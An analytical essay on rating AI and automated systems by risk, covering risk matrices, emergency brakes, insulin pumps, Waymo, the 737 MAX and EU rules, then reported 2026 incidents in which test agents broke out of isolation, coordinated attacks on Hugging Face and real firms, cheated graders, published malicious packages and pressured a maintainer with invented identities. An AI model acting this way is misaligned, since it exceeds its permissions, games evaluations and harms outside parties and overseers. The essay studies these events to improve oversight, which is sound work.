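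The signature changes the rating most on the military grid. A suspension can't take effect if the caseworker does nothing, so the software counts as merely influential and its rating loosens from 1 to 4. An assessor could argue for category 3, which would give a rating of 3. Yet the signature reduces the harm by only 5%. The version with effective review does about a fifth as much damage but gets a stricter rating. The grid is built on the assumption that people who receive information use it well, which is more plausible for a trained weapons operator than for a caseworker with a quota.

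The duties for a system should depend on its risk before safeguards, as they roughly do in the EU list, rather than on the latest estimate of harm. If good review moved a system to a level where the law no longer required review, the agency could abolish the review office and keep the rating until someone noticed. The agency would report the harm that remains with safeguards as a separate figure, which shows whether the duties are working. Canada's 15% deduction mixes the two measures.

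### Cox's proof about risk matrices

The reversal in the military column is an example of a more general weakness. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox proved that the common kind of matrix, which rates risks by how often something happens and how bad it is, can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

The proof is geometrical. If risk is frequency times severity, all points with the same risk lie on a curve. The cells of a matrix have straight edges, so some of these curves pass through cells with different ratings. A point just below such a curve in the higher-rated cell has a smaller risk than a point just above it in the lower-rated cell, yet it gets the higher rating. Moving the edges changes where this happens but doesn't prevent it.

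The error can be large. Suppose a risk matrix groups probabilities from 1% to 10% in one band. Within that band, it rates "serious" losses of $1,000 to $10,000 as medium risk and "grave" losses above $10,000 as high risk.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1.1% | $11,000 | $121 | High |
| Hazard B | 9% | $9,000 | $810 | Medium |

An agency that dealt with the high risk first would leave the one that is nearly seven times larger.

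Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. In his example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. The matrix rates a hazard low if both are under 0.5 and medium if one is above it. If frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, a hazard at 0.375 on both scales has a risk of 0.14 and a low rating, while one with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.065 and a medium rating. Every low-rated hazard then has a higher risk than every medium-rated one, so someone who used the matrix to choose between them would be wrong each time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Such patterns are plausible for AI systems, since people tend to allow frequent errors only where each one does little harm.

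The proof doesn't apply directly to the grid in MIL-STD-882E, which uses the degree of control instead of the frequency used in an ordinary matrix. The grid's cells specify how much testing is required and aren't meant to estimate expected loss.

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticism. The risk consultant Julian Talbot argues in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix gives people a common format and makes them discuss a risk, and that the discussion is often worth more than the rating. This is probably true when nobody in the meeting has good data. It is a weaker defence when the rating determines a legal duty, because the duty depends on the cell, not the discussion. It also doesn't help an agency that has the numbers and could multiply them.

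In *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), E. S. Levine gave a more technical reply, proposing logarithmic scales. If each band covers ten times the range of the one before, the curves of equal risk become straight diagonals, and the ratings can follow them. If each diagonal has its own rating, a hazard rated one step higher than another can still be smaller, but by at most a factor of ten, and a hazard rated two steps higher is always larger.

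On such a scale, the playlist recommender's 60,000 wasted plays at one cent each rank four steps below the benefit-suspension system's 2,000 errors at $2,000 each, so the order of the two systems is certain. The version of the benefit-suspension system with clear reasons gets the same rating as the original, because 1,400 and 2,000 errors a year fall in the same band.

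## Systems that act alone and reduce harm

A car's automatic emergency brake would get a severe rating under several of these schemes. It acts without the driver's approval, the driver has almost no time to overrule it, a mistake can kill someone, and few drivers could explain why it braked at a given moment. It scores a 1, the strictest level, by analogy with the military grid, because the worst accident is catastrophic. Yet cars with automatic emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it.

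That figure comes from Jessica Cicchino's *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017). She used police reports from 22 US states for 2010 to 2014 to compare cars that had the optional equipment with cars of the same models that did not.

| What the car does | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
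|---|---|---|
| Warns the driver | 27% | 20% |
| Warns the driver and can brake by itself | 50% | 56% |

A warning is only a recommendation, so here the version with more authority prevented more harm. (The two rows cover different sets of models, so the gap is only a rough measure of what braking adds.)

An automatic brake that had to wait for the driver's approval would act too late. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, and hard braking stops it in about 12 metres. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once stops with 8 metres to spare. If the driver takes a second and a half to read a message and approve it, the car covers 21 metres in that time, so it hits the child at full speed. The harm formula also leaves out the benefit of preventing that accident.

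The main criticism of the brake is that it sometimes stops a car for no reason. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints about this. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind than to hit anyone, so Cicchino's 50% leaves out much of the harm that false alarms could do. Buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, so the brake may not account for the whole 50%. A system that reduces crashes on average may also fail in some conditions. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars whose brakes respond to pedestrians, but no difference on dark roads without street lights.

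### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too much can make them unconscious within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and a program adjusts the pump. The program can make up to 288 adjustments a day, about a third of them while the patient is asleep and can't approve them.

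Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) tested one such system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. All 168 participants had a glucose sensor, and the control group used a pump without the closed loop, so the groups differed mainly in whether the system adjusted the insulin dose. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the closed loop and remained at 59% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

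More time in range does not guarantee fewer emergencies, and a six-month trial of 168 people is too small and short to measure how often those happen. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, and one person with the closed loop had ketoacidosis after a pump failure. *Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Therapy and Risk of Severe Hypoglycaemia and Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Young People* (Karges and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of nearly 14,000 young people to study these rare events. Those with a closed loop had fewer comas from low blood sugar (0.62 per 100 patient-years, against 0.91 for those who controlled the pump themselves) but more ketoacidosis (1.74 against 0.96). Patients were not assigned at random, so those who were already struggling may have been more likely to get the automated system. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep counting emergencies after a trial has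 shown better average glucose.

### Driverless taxis

Driving is a much broader task than braking or dosing insulin. Most of the evidence on driverless taxis concerns one company, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The best outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

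Waymo publishes newer figures of its own, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Both sources report injury crashes:

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |

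The rates differ because Waymo counts any injury that someone alleges, raises the human figure to allow for crashes that police never hear about, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both methods give almost the same percentage, which is reassuring, but less so than agreement between two separate datasets would be, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

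Companies had to report even a scraped bumper, which people often don't report to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes and set aside 308. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203, so its advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly set aside 139 of the 308. That seems unlikely, especially as they counted the doubtful cases against Waymo.

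Deaths are harder to compare. None of the crashes in the IIHS data was fatal, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. Waymo still doesn't publish a separate fatality rate because it has driven too few miles to estimate one. It does report 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers.

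Of the 64 cars, 31 were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. This explains part of the lower injury rate, but probably not most of it, because crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82% less frequent, and whether an airbag opens doesn't depend on anyone being in the Waymo.

Critics also say that the comparison with human drivers mainly shows that emergency braking works, but the figures don't support this. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their complaint that new cars full of sensors are being compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. By Waymo's account, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would cut the total by about an eighth. In a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer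 Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars.

These findings can't be generalized to all driverless cars. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 crashes serious enough to report in the same IIHS data. It published too little about its mileage to calculate a crash rate.

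### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's cars have also had a series of faults, most of which hardly show up in its crash statistics:

- In December 2025 it recalled its software because of school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing.
- In May 2026 the problem was water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.
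- In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 systems, by NHTSA's count, because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways.
- In November 2026 two more recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the reasons as closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Some of the repairs seem not to have worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November because most of the school-bus violations came after the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that they had again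 entered active construction zones, despite corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries.

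The recalls are consistent with the low crash rate. The crash figures cover surface streets, so they don't show how safe the cars are on freeways. They also omit cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, though that kind of behaviour will eventually kill a child. Crash counts that ignore mileage, by contrast, overstate the danger. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that crashes involving Waymo tripled in the city last year as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles fell.

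Unlike a bad driver, a software fault affects every car that runs the software at the same time. A single update can also repair all of them, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of people, but only if someone checks afterwards that the update worked.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it so that the plane would handle like older 737s when the nose was too high. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the nose and the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

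Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that the company assumed they would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. The NTSB found that Boeing had also not tested how crews would react to the full set of alarms a faulty sensor would trigger.

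The pilots were in the loop and had switches that could cut off the motor MCAS used, but they had too little information and time. After the first crash, Boeing told airlines which procedure to use. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but could not then turn the trim wheel by hand at the speed they were flying.

When US regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS still acted without the pilots' approval, but it now compared readings from both sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too far, and could no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

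### What separates these systems

| | Emergency brake | Insulin pump | Waymo's taxis | MCAS in 2018 | Benefit-suspension system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set of actions | Yes | Yes | No, but limited to certain areas | Yes | Yes |
| Measured error rate | Good for crashes, poor for false alarms | Good for glucose, weaker for emergencies | Good for crashes on surface streets | No | No |
| Safe fallback | The driver keeps driving | A preset dose | The car stops or asks a remote helper | Switches, with little time to use them | Payments could continue, but don't |
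| Known human baseline | Same models without the brake | Patients who control the pump | Police-reported crashes | None for this task | None |
| Independent incident reporting | Police reports | Reports to the FDA | Mandatory crash reports, voluntary mileage | Aviation reports, with a crucial gap | None |

A narrow set of actions is not enough to make a system safe, because MCAS had the narrowest of all and still caused harm. Narrowness helps mainly by making the other conditions easier to meet. Engineers can test one kind of braking in most of the situations it will face, but they can't do that for city driving. Waymo has partly compensated by limiting where its cars go, and much of its recent trouble began when it added freeways.

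A gap in the reporting of MCAS incidents may have led to 189 deaths. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. That crew used the cut-out switches and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, and the next crew took off without knowing they had been used.

Being able to explain the system mattered less than these conditions. Few patients could explain their pump's algorithm, but a randomised trial measured its effects. MCAS was fairly simple, but understanding it would have helped only people who knew it existed.

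The benefit-suspension system also lacks the best excuse for acting alone, which is speed. Nobody is hurt if a suspension waits two weeks.

### Risk before safeguards, after them and against people

These cases are easier to judge with three measures of risk. *Risk before safeguards* is the harm a system could do if nothing caught its errors, and for an emergency brake it is very high. *Risk after safeguards* is the risk that remains with sensors, limits and reviewers in place. *Relative risk* compares the risk after safeguards with what would happen without the system. A driverless taxi can have a high risk before safeguards and still be safer than the alternative.

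Comparing the system with people is complicated because people can have safeguards too. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers, deciding alone, would wrongly suspend 1,000 people a year, at a cost of $2,000 each. The review office described earlier catches 80% of errors, whether a caseworker or the system makes them.

| | No review office | With the review office |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides | $4,000,000 | $800,000 |
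| Caseworkers decide | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |

The fairest baseline for an automated system is the best alternative the agency could realistically afford. An agency that wanted to automate could truthfully report that its system, with review, does $1.2 million less harm than caseworkers do today, even though the reduction comes from the review office and caseworkers with the same office would do even less harm. For driverless taxis, the fairest baseline would probably be an attentive driver in a new car with emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a lower crash rate than the average driver's doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe".

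### A high rating as a demand for evidence

Someone who defends the usual rule of thumb can accept all of this. On this view, a high rating means that developers must show that a system won't cause harm, and is not a prediction that it will. The developers of the emergency brake and the insulin pump have largely shown this. MCAS supports this reply well. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed the pilots would respond quickly. A higher rating would have required a more thorough analysis, which might well have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

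But the reply holds only if good evidence can change what the developer may do. At its two highest levels, Canada requires a person to make the final decision, however well the system performs. That may be reasonable for decisions about benefits, but a similar rule for cars would ban automatic emergency braking. The reply also fails when buyers or the press treat the rating as a measure of danger, since a hospital might then choose manual dosing over a well-tested and more reliable pump.

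The evidence must also be possible to get. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. If a regulator demanded this evidence before launch, a small test fleet could never provide it, and if the cars really were safer, people would die in the meantime. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which releasing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the conclusion depends on the cars already being safer, which is in dispute. A better answer is to let a fleet grow in stages, approve each new type of road based on results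 from the last, and require operators to report mileage.

The benefits agency has a much easier task. Before letting its system stop any payments, it can run the system alongside the caseworkers for a year, have independent experts check a sample of the cases where the two disagree, and learn how often each is wrong.

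## AI agents that leave the domain they were assigned

The benefits agency can learn a lot from a year of parallel running because its system does only one thing. The playlist recommender also does only one thing, which is a large part of why it is low risk. It can only produce lists of songs, so if it goes wrong, the listener gets a bad list. An assessor who writes "music" on the form has described both the system's purpose and the limits of what it can do.

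The domain an AI agent is assigned can be very different from the domains it can act in. Suppose a music service rebuilds its recommender around a general-purpose language model and tells it to keep each listener supplied with songs and concerts. The service gives the agent access to the listener's email, a payment card and a web browser. It still presents the agent as a music product, and the agent's purpose hasn't changed.

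| Tool | Why a music agent might need it | What else it can now affect |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Finding tickets, asking a venue for a refund | Medical and legal letters, password resets, messages to an employer in the listener's name |
| Payment card | Buying tickets | The rent money |
| Web browser | Comparing prices | Any online form, including job applications and benefit claims |

The music agent could do serious harm without failing dramatically. It might search a listener's inbox for concert tickets and archive everything else to make the next search faster. If one of the archived messages asks her to attend a medical review, she misses the review and her disability payments stop, which is the same loss that the benefit-suspension system caused.

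The service can instruct the agent to stick to music, but that only works if the model follows the instruction. The old recommender couldn't archive a letter even if told to.

### The 2026 incidents

Several AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in 2026 and reached real people and companies. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives its own account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describe other cases.

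| Who ran the test | The task | Outsiders affected | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data | Hugging Face, one customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and a user's account at a third company | About 700 agents, of tens of thousands launched |
| Anthropic | Retrieve hidden data from a fictional organisation's computers | Three real organisations in the cases it disclosed in July | 6 of 141,006 runs |
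| AISI | Solve a security challenge on a simulated network | People who maintain or use public software projects, though AISI found no resulting harm | 10 of 122 runs |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access. METR found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave each other messages and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

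If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% took part. That rate would be more reassuring if the agents had failed independently. The harm formula counts errors one at a time, but each agent's discoveries were available to hundreds of others. One agent noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", while others refused to join.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack couldn't have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had found the answer. An assessor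 could hardly have predicted this harm from the task description.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

In Anthropic's tests, its Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, and then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. A third broke into an unrelated organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

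In July, Anthropic said these cases were closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It now thought the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as serious as these.

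Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never gave a model the chance to attack anyone. When Anthropic tested models in a similar situation, Claude Mythos 5, which had published the package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

AISI's results also varied by model. The ten runs that went out of bounds were nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions it counted to one agent's sustained effort.

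### How far this applies to ordinary products

All of these agents were doing security exercises that told them to break into something, an instruction a music agent doesn't have. The testers had also switched off safeguards that normally come with the products, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI found that its production setup and system prompt can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

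These are good reasons not to apply the 21% or the 80% to a consumer product, but weaker reasons to ignore the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in concluding that their products are safe, and Anthropic had only just arranged for METR to investigate its incidents when it published the September assessment. A hundredfold reduction is large, but a popular product may run thousands of times as many tasks as a test, even if few of them resemble a hacking exercise.

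A minor event in OpenAI's technical report seems more relevant to the music service than the break-in does. In May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, and it tried unsuccessfully to compromise one of the few services it could reach. This was a single case in a training environment, but nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, and completing spreadsheets would have looked like a low-risk purpose.

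The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. An assessor can't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many tasks those agents did in total.

### What the draft EU guidelines do about agents

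Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines largely prevents providers from keeping a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category by describing its purpose vaguely. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. This applies especially when the system is capable of those uses and people could reasonably be expected to use it that way.

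Suppose the music service advertises its agent as "an assistant for your whole life, starting with music". A regulator could well conclude that the agent's purpose includes sorting job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Banning recruitment in the service's terms wouldn't prevent this if its adverts showed a manager using the agent to choose whom to interview. Any limits must be clear and consistent across all the service's materials.

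Paragraph 75 covers systems that a provider has split into parts. Suppose the benefits agency buys three agents, one to file a claimant's records, one to summarise them and one to recommend a decision. The filing agent might qualify as a minor procedural tool on its own. But if the combined output materially influences decisions about individual claimants, the European Commission would assess all three as a single high-risk system. The paragraph explicitly includes agents that work through linked actions, as long as together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

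Paragraph 90 adds that a part of such a system can't use the exemptions for minor tasks. This wording is broader than paragraph 75's. Read literally, it could deny the exemptions to any tool in an agentic system, even one that never influences a decision. That is probably unintended, since paragraph 76 still allows the exemptions for functions that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence a case.

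### What a test of purpose misses

If the music service says clearly and consistently that its agent is only for music, the agent can keep its access to email, payments and the web and still stay outside the high-risk category, even if the service expects some listeners to use it to fill in benefit claims. Paragraph 10 distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a use that the service has properly excluded would count as misuse. The Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse in their risk management only if their system is already high-risk.

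Under paragraph 14, a company can take on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using the music agent to screen job applicants. But when the agent archives a letter about a medical review, nobody has changed its purpose.

The rule on linked systems has a similar gap because it covers only components that someone has configured for a high-risk purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face linked themselves together, against OpenAI's intentions, and breaking into a technology company isn't a listed use. Paragraph 78 also places the assessment before a system goes on the market or into service, and an internal research model may never reach that point.

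Other legal rules still apply to much of what an agent does outside its assigned domain. The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a listener whose money disappears may have a claim against the music service or her bank. But these rules don't make the agent high-risk, so the music service would not have to meet the oversight duties for high-risk systems.

### Rating an agent by what it can reach

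An assessor could ignore the word "music" and ask what is the worst the agent could do with each tool before anyone stopped it. This gives the service a reason to limit permissions. Suppose the agents carry out a million tasks a year, and in one in 100,000 an agent spends all the money it can reach. The ten failures cost $30,000 if each card gives access to $3,000, and $1,000 if each is a prepaid card that holds $100.

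Spending limits help even more when many agents fail at once. If someone hides an instruction on a popular ticket site and 5,000 agents obey it in one afternoon, the loss is $15 million with ordinary cards and $500,000 with prepaid ones. The service can see the value of the limit without knowing how likely such an attack is.

Restricting the agent makes it less useful. It can't buy two $80 tickets with a $100 card, so the listener has to add money first. Like the framework by Liu and colleagues, rating by reach tends to put too many agents in the top tier, because an unrestricted browser can reach nearly anything.

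A list of tools may also understate what an agent can reach. Narayanan and Nagaraj's score for banks counts only the tools in an agent's declared toolset. In Anthropic's evaluations, that declaration would have wrongly listed the agent as having no internet access. Mythos 5 also lacked an email address that it needed for its attack. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number to register one, then found a free email provider that didn't require a number. Raters therefore have to test an agent's boundaries as well as read its configuration. Checking whether an agent can open an outside website takes minutes, but finding every unknown flaw in its isolation is far harder. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had tested.

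### Rating it again after changes

An assessor could also rate the agent again whenever its tools, permissions or users change. The playlist recommender's low rating was correct only until it got a payment card. Narayanan and Nagaraj would automate part of this. Their system scans an agent's configuration at regular intervals and each time someone edits it. It also looks for new versions of the underlying model, which an outside supplier may update without asking the bank.

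AISI's incident shows why a change of model should prompt a new risk rating. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities improved. A rule that required a new rating only when tools, permissions or users changed would not have applied when AISI switched to a more capable model.

A change in who uses the agent is harder to detect automatically. If the music service starts selling its agent to care homes, some of the people whose email and money it handles will have dementia. They are less likely to notice a strange purchase, so c falls and s probably rises. The configuration stays the same, so someone in sales would have to tell the assessor about the new users.

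Frequent re-rating takes a lot of work. Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 samples of an agent's reasoning to set the baseline for the top tier, as well as tests against hidden instructions. If a company has 20 such agents and changes each one monthly, re-rating them after every change would take 120,000 samples a year. At ten minutes each, people would need 20,000 hours to read them, or about 12 staff-years. Reading 1% would take a manageable 200 hours but could easily miss a rare failure.

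False alarms add to the work of monitoring agents. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a common way of setting the threshold for detecting a change in an agent's reasoning flagged about 90% of top-tier agents whose behaviour had not changed. Their own method removed these false alarms, though only in simulated data. Staff who have to investigate nine out of every ten unchanged agents will probably start approving flagged agents without checking them.

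| Incident | Would rating by reach have helped? | Would re-rating have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only if assessors had assumed that agents could escape the isolation | Perhaps, if earlier escapes had triggered it |
| Anthropic | Yes, if someone had tested the connection | Only if it included the same test |
| AISI | Yes, since internet access was deliberate | Yes, if a new model counted as a change |

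For the music service, limiting permissions is probably the better place to start, because it also reduces the work of re-rating. If an agent can spend at most $100, a new model doesn't raise that limit, so the service can concentrate its tests on email and the browser. This works only if the card issuer enforces the limit. If the limit is only written in the agent's instructions, the service has to test it again with every new model.
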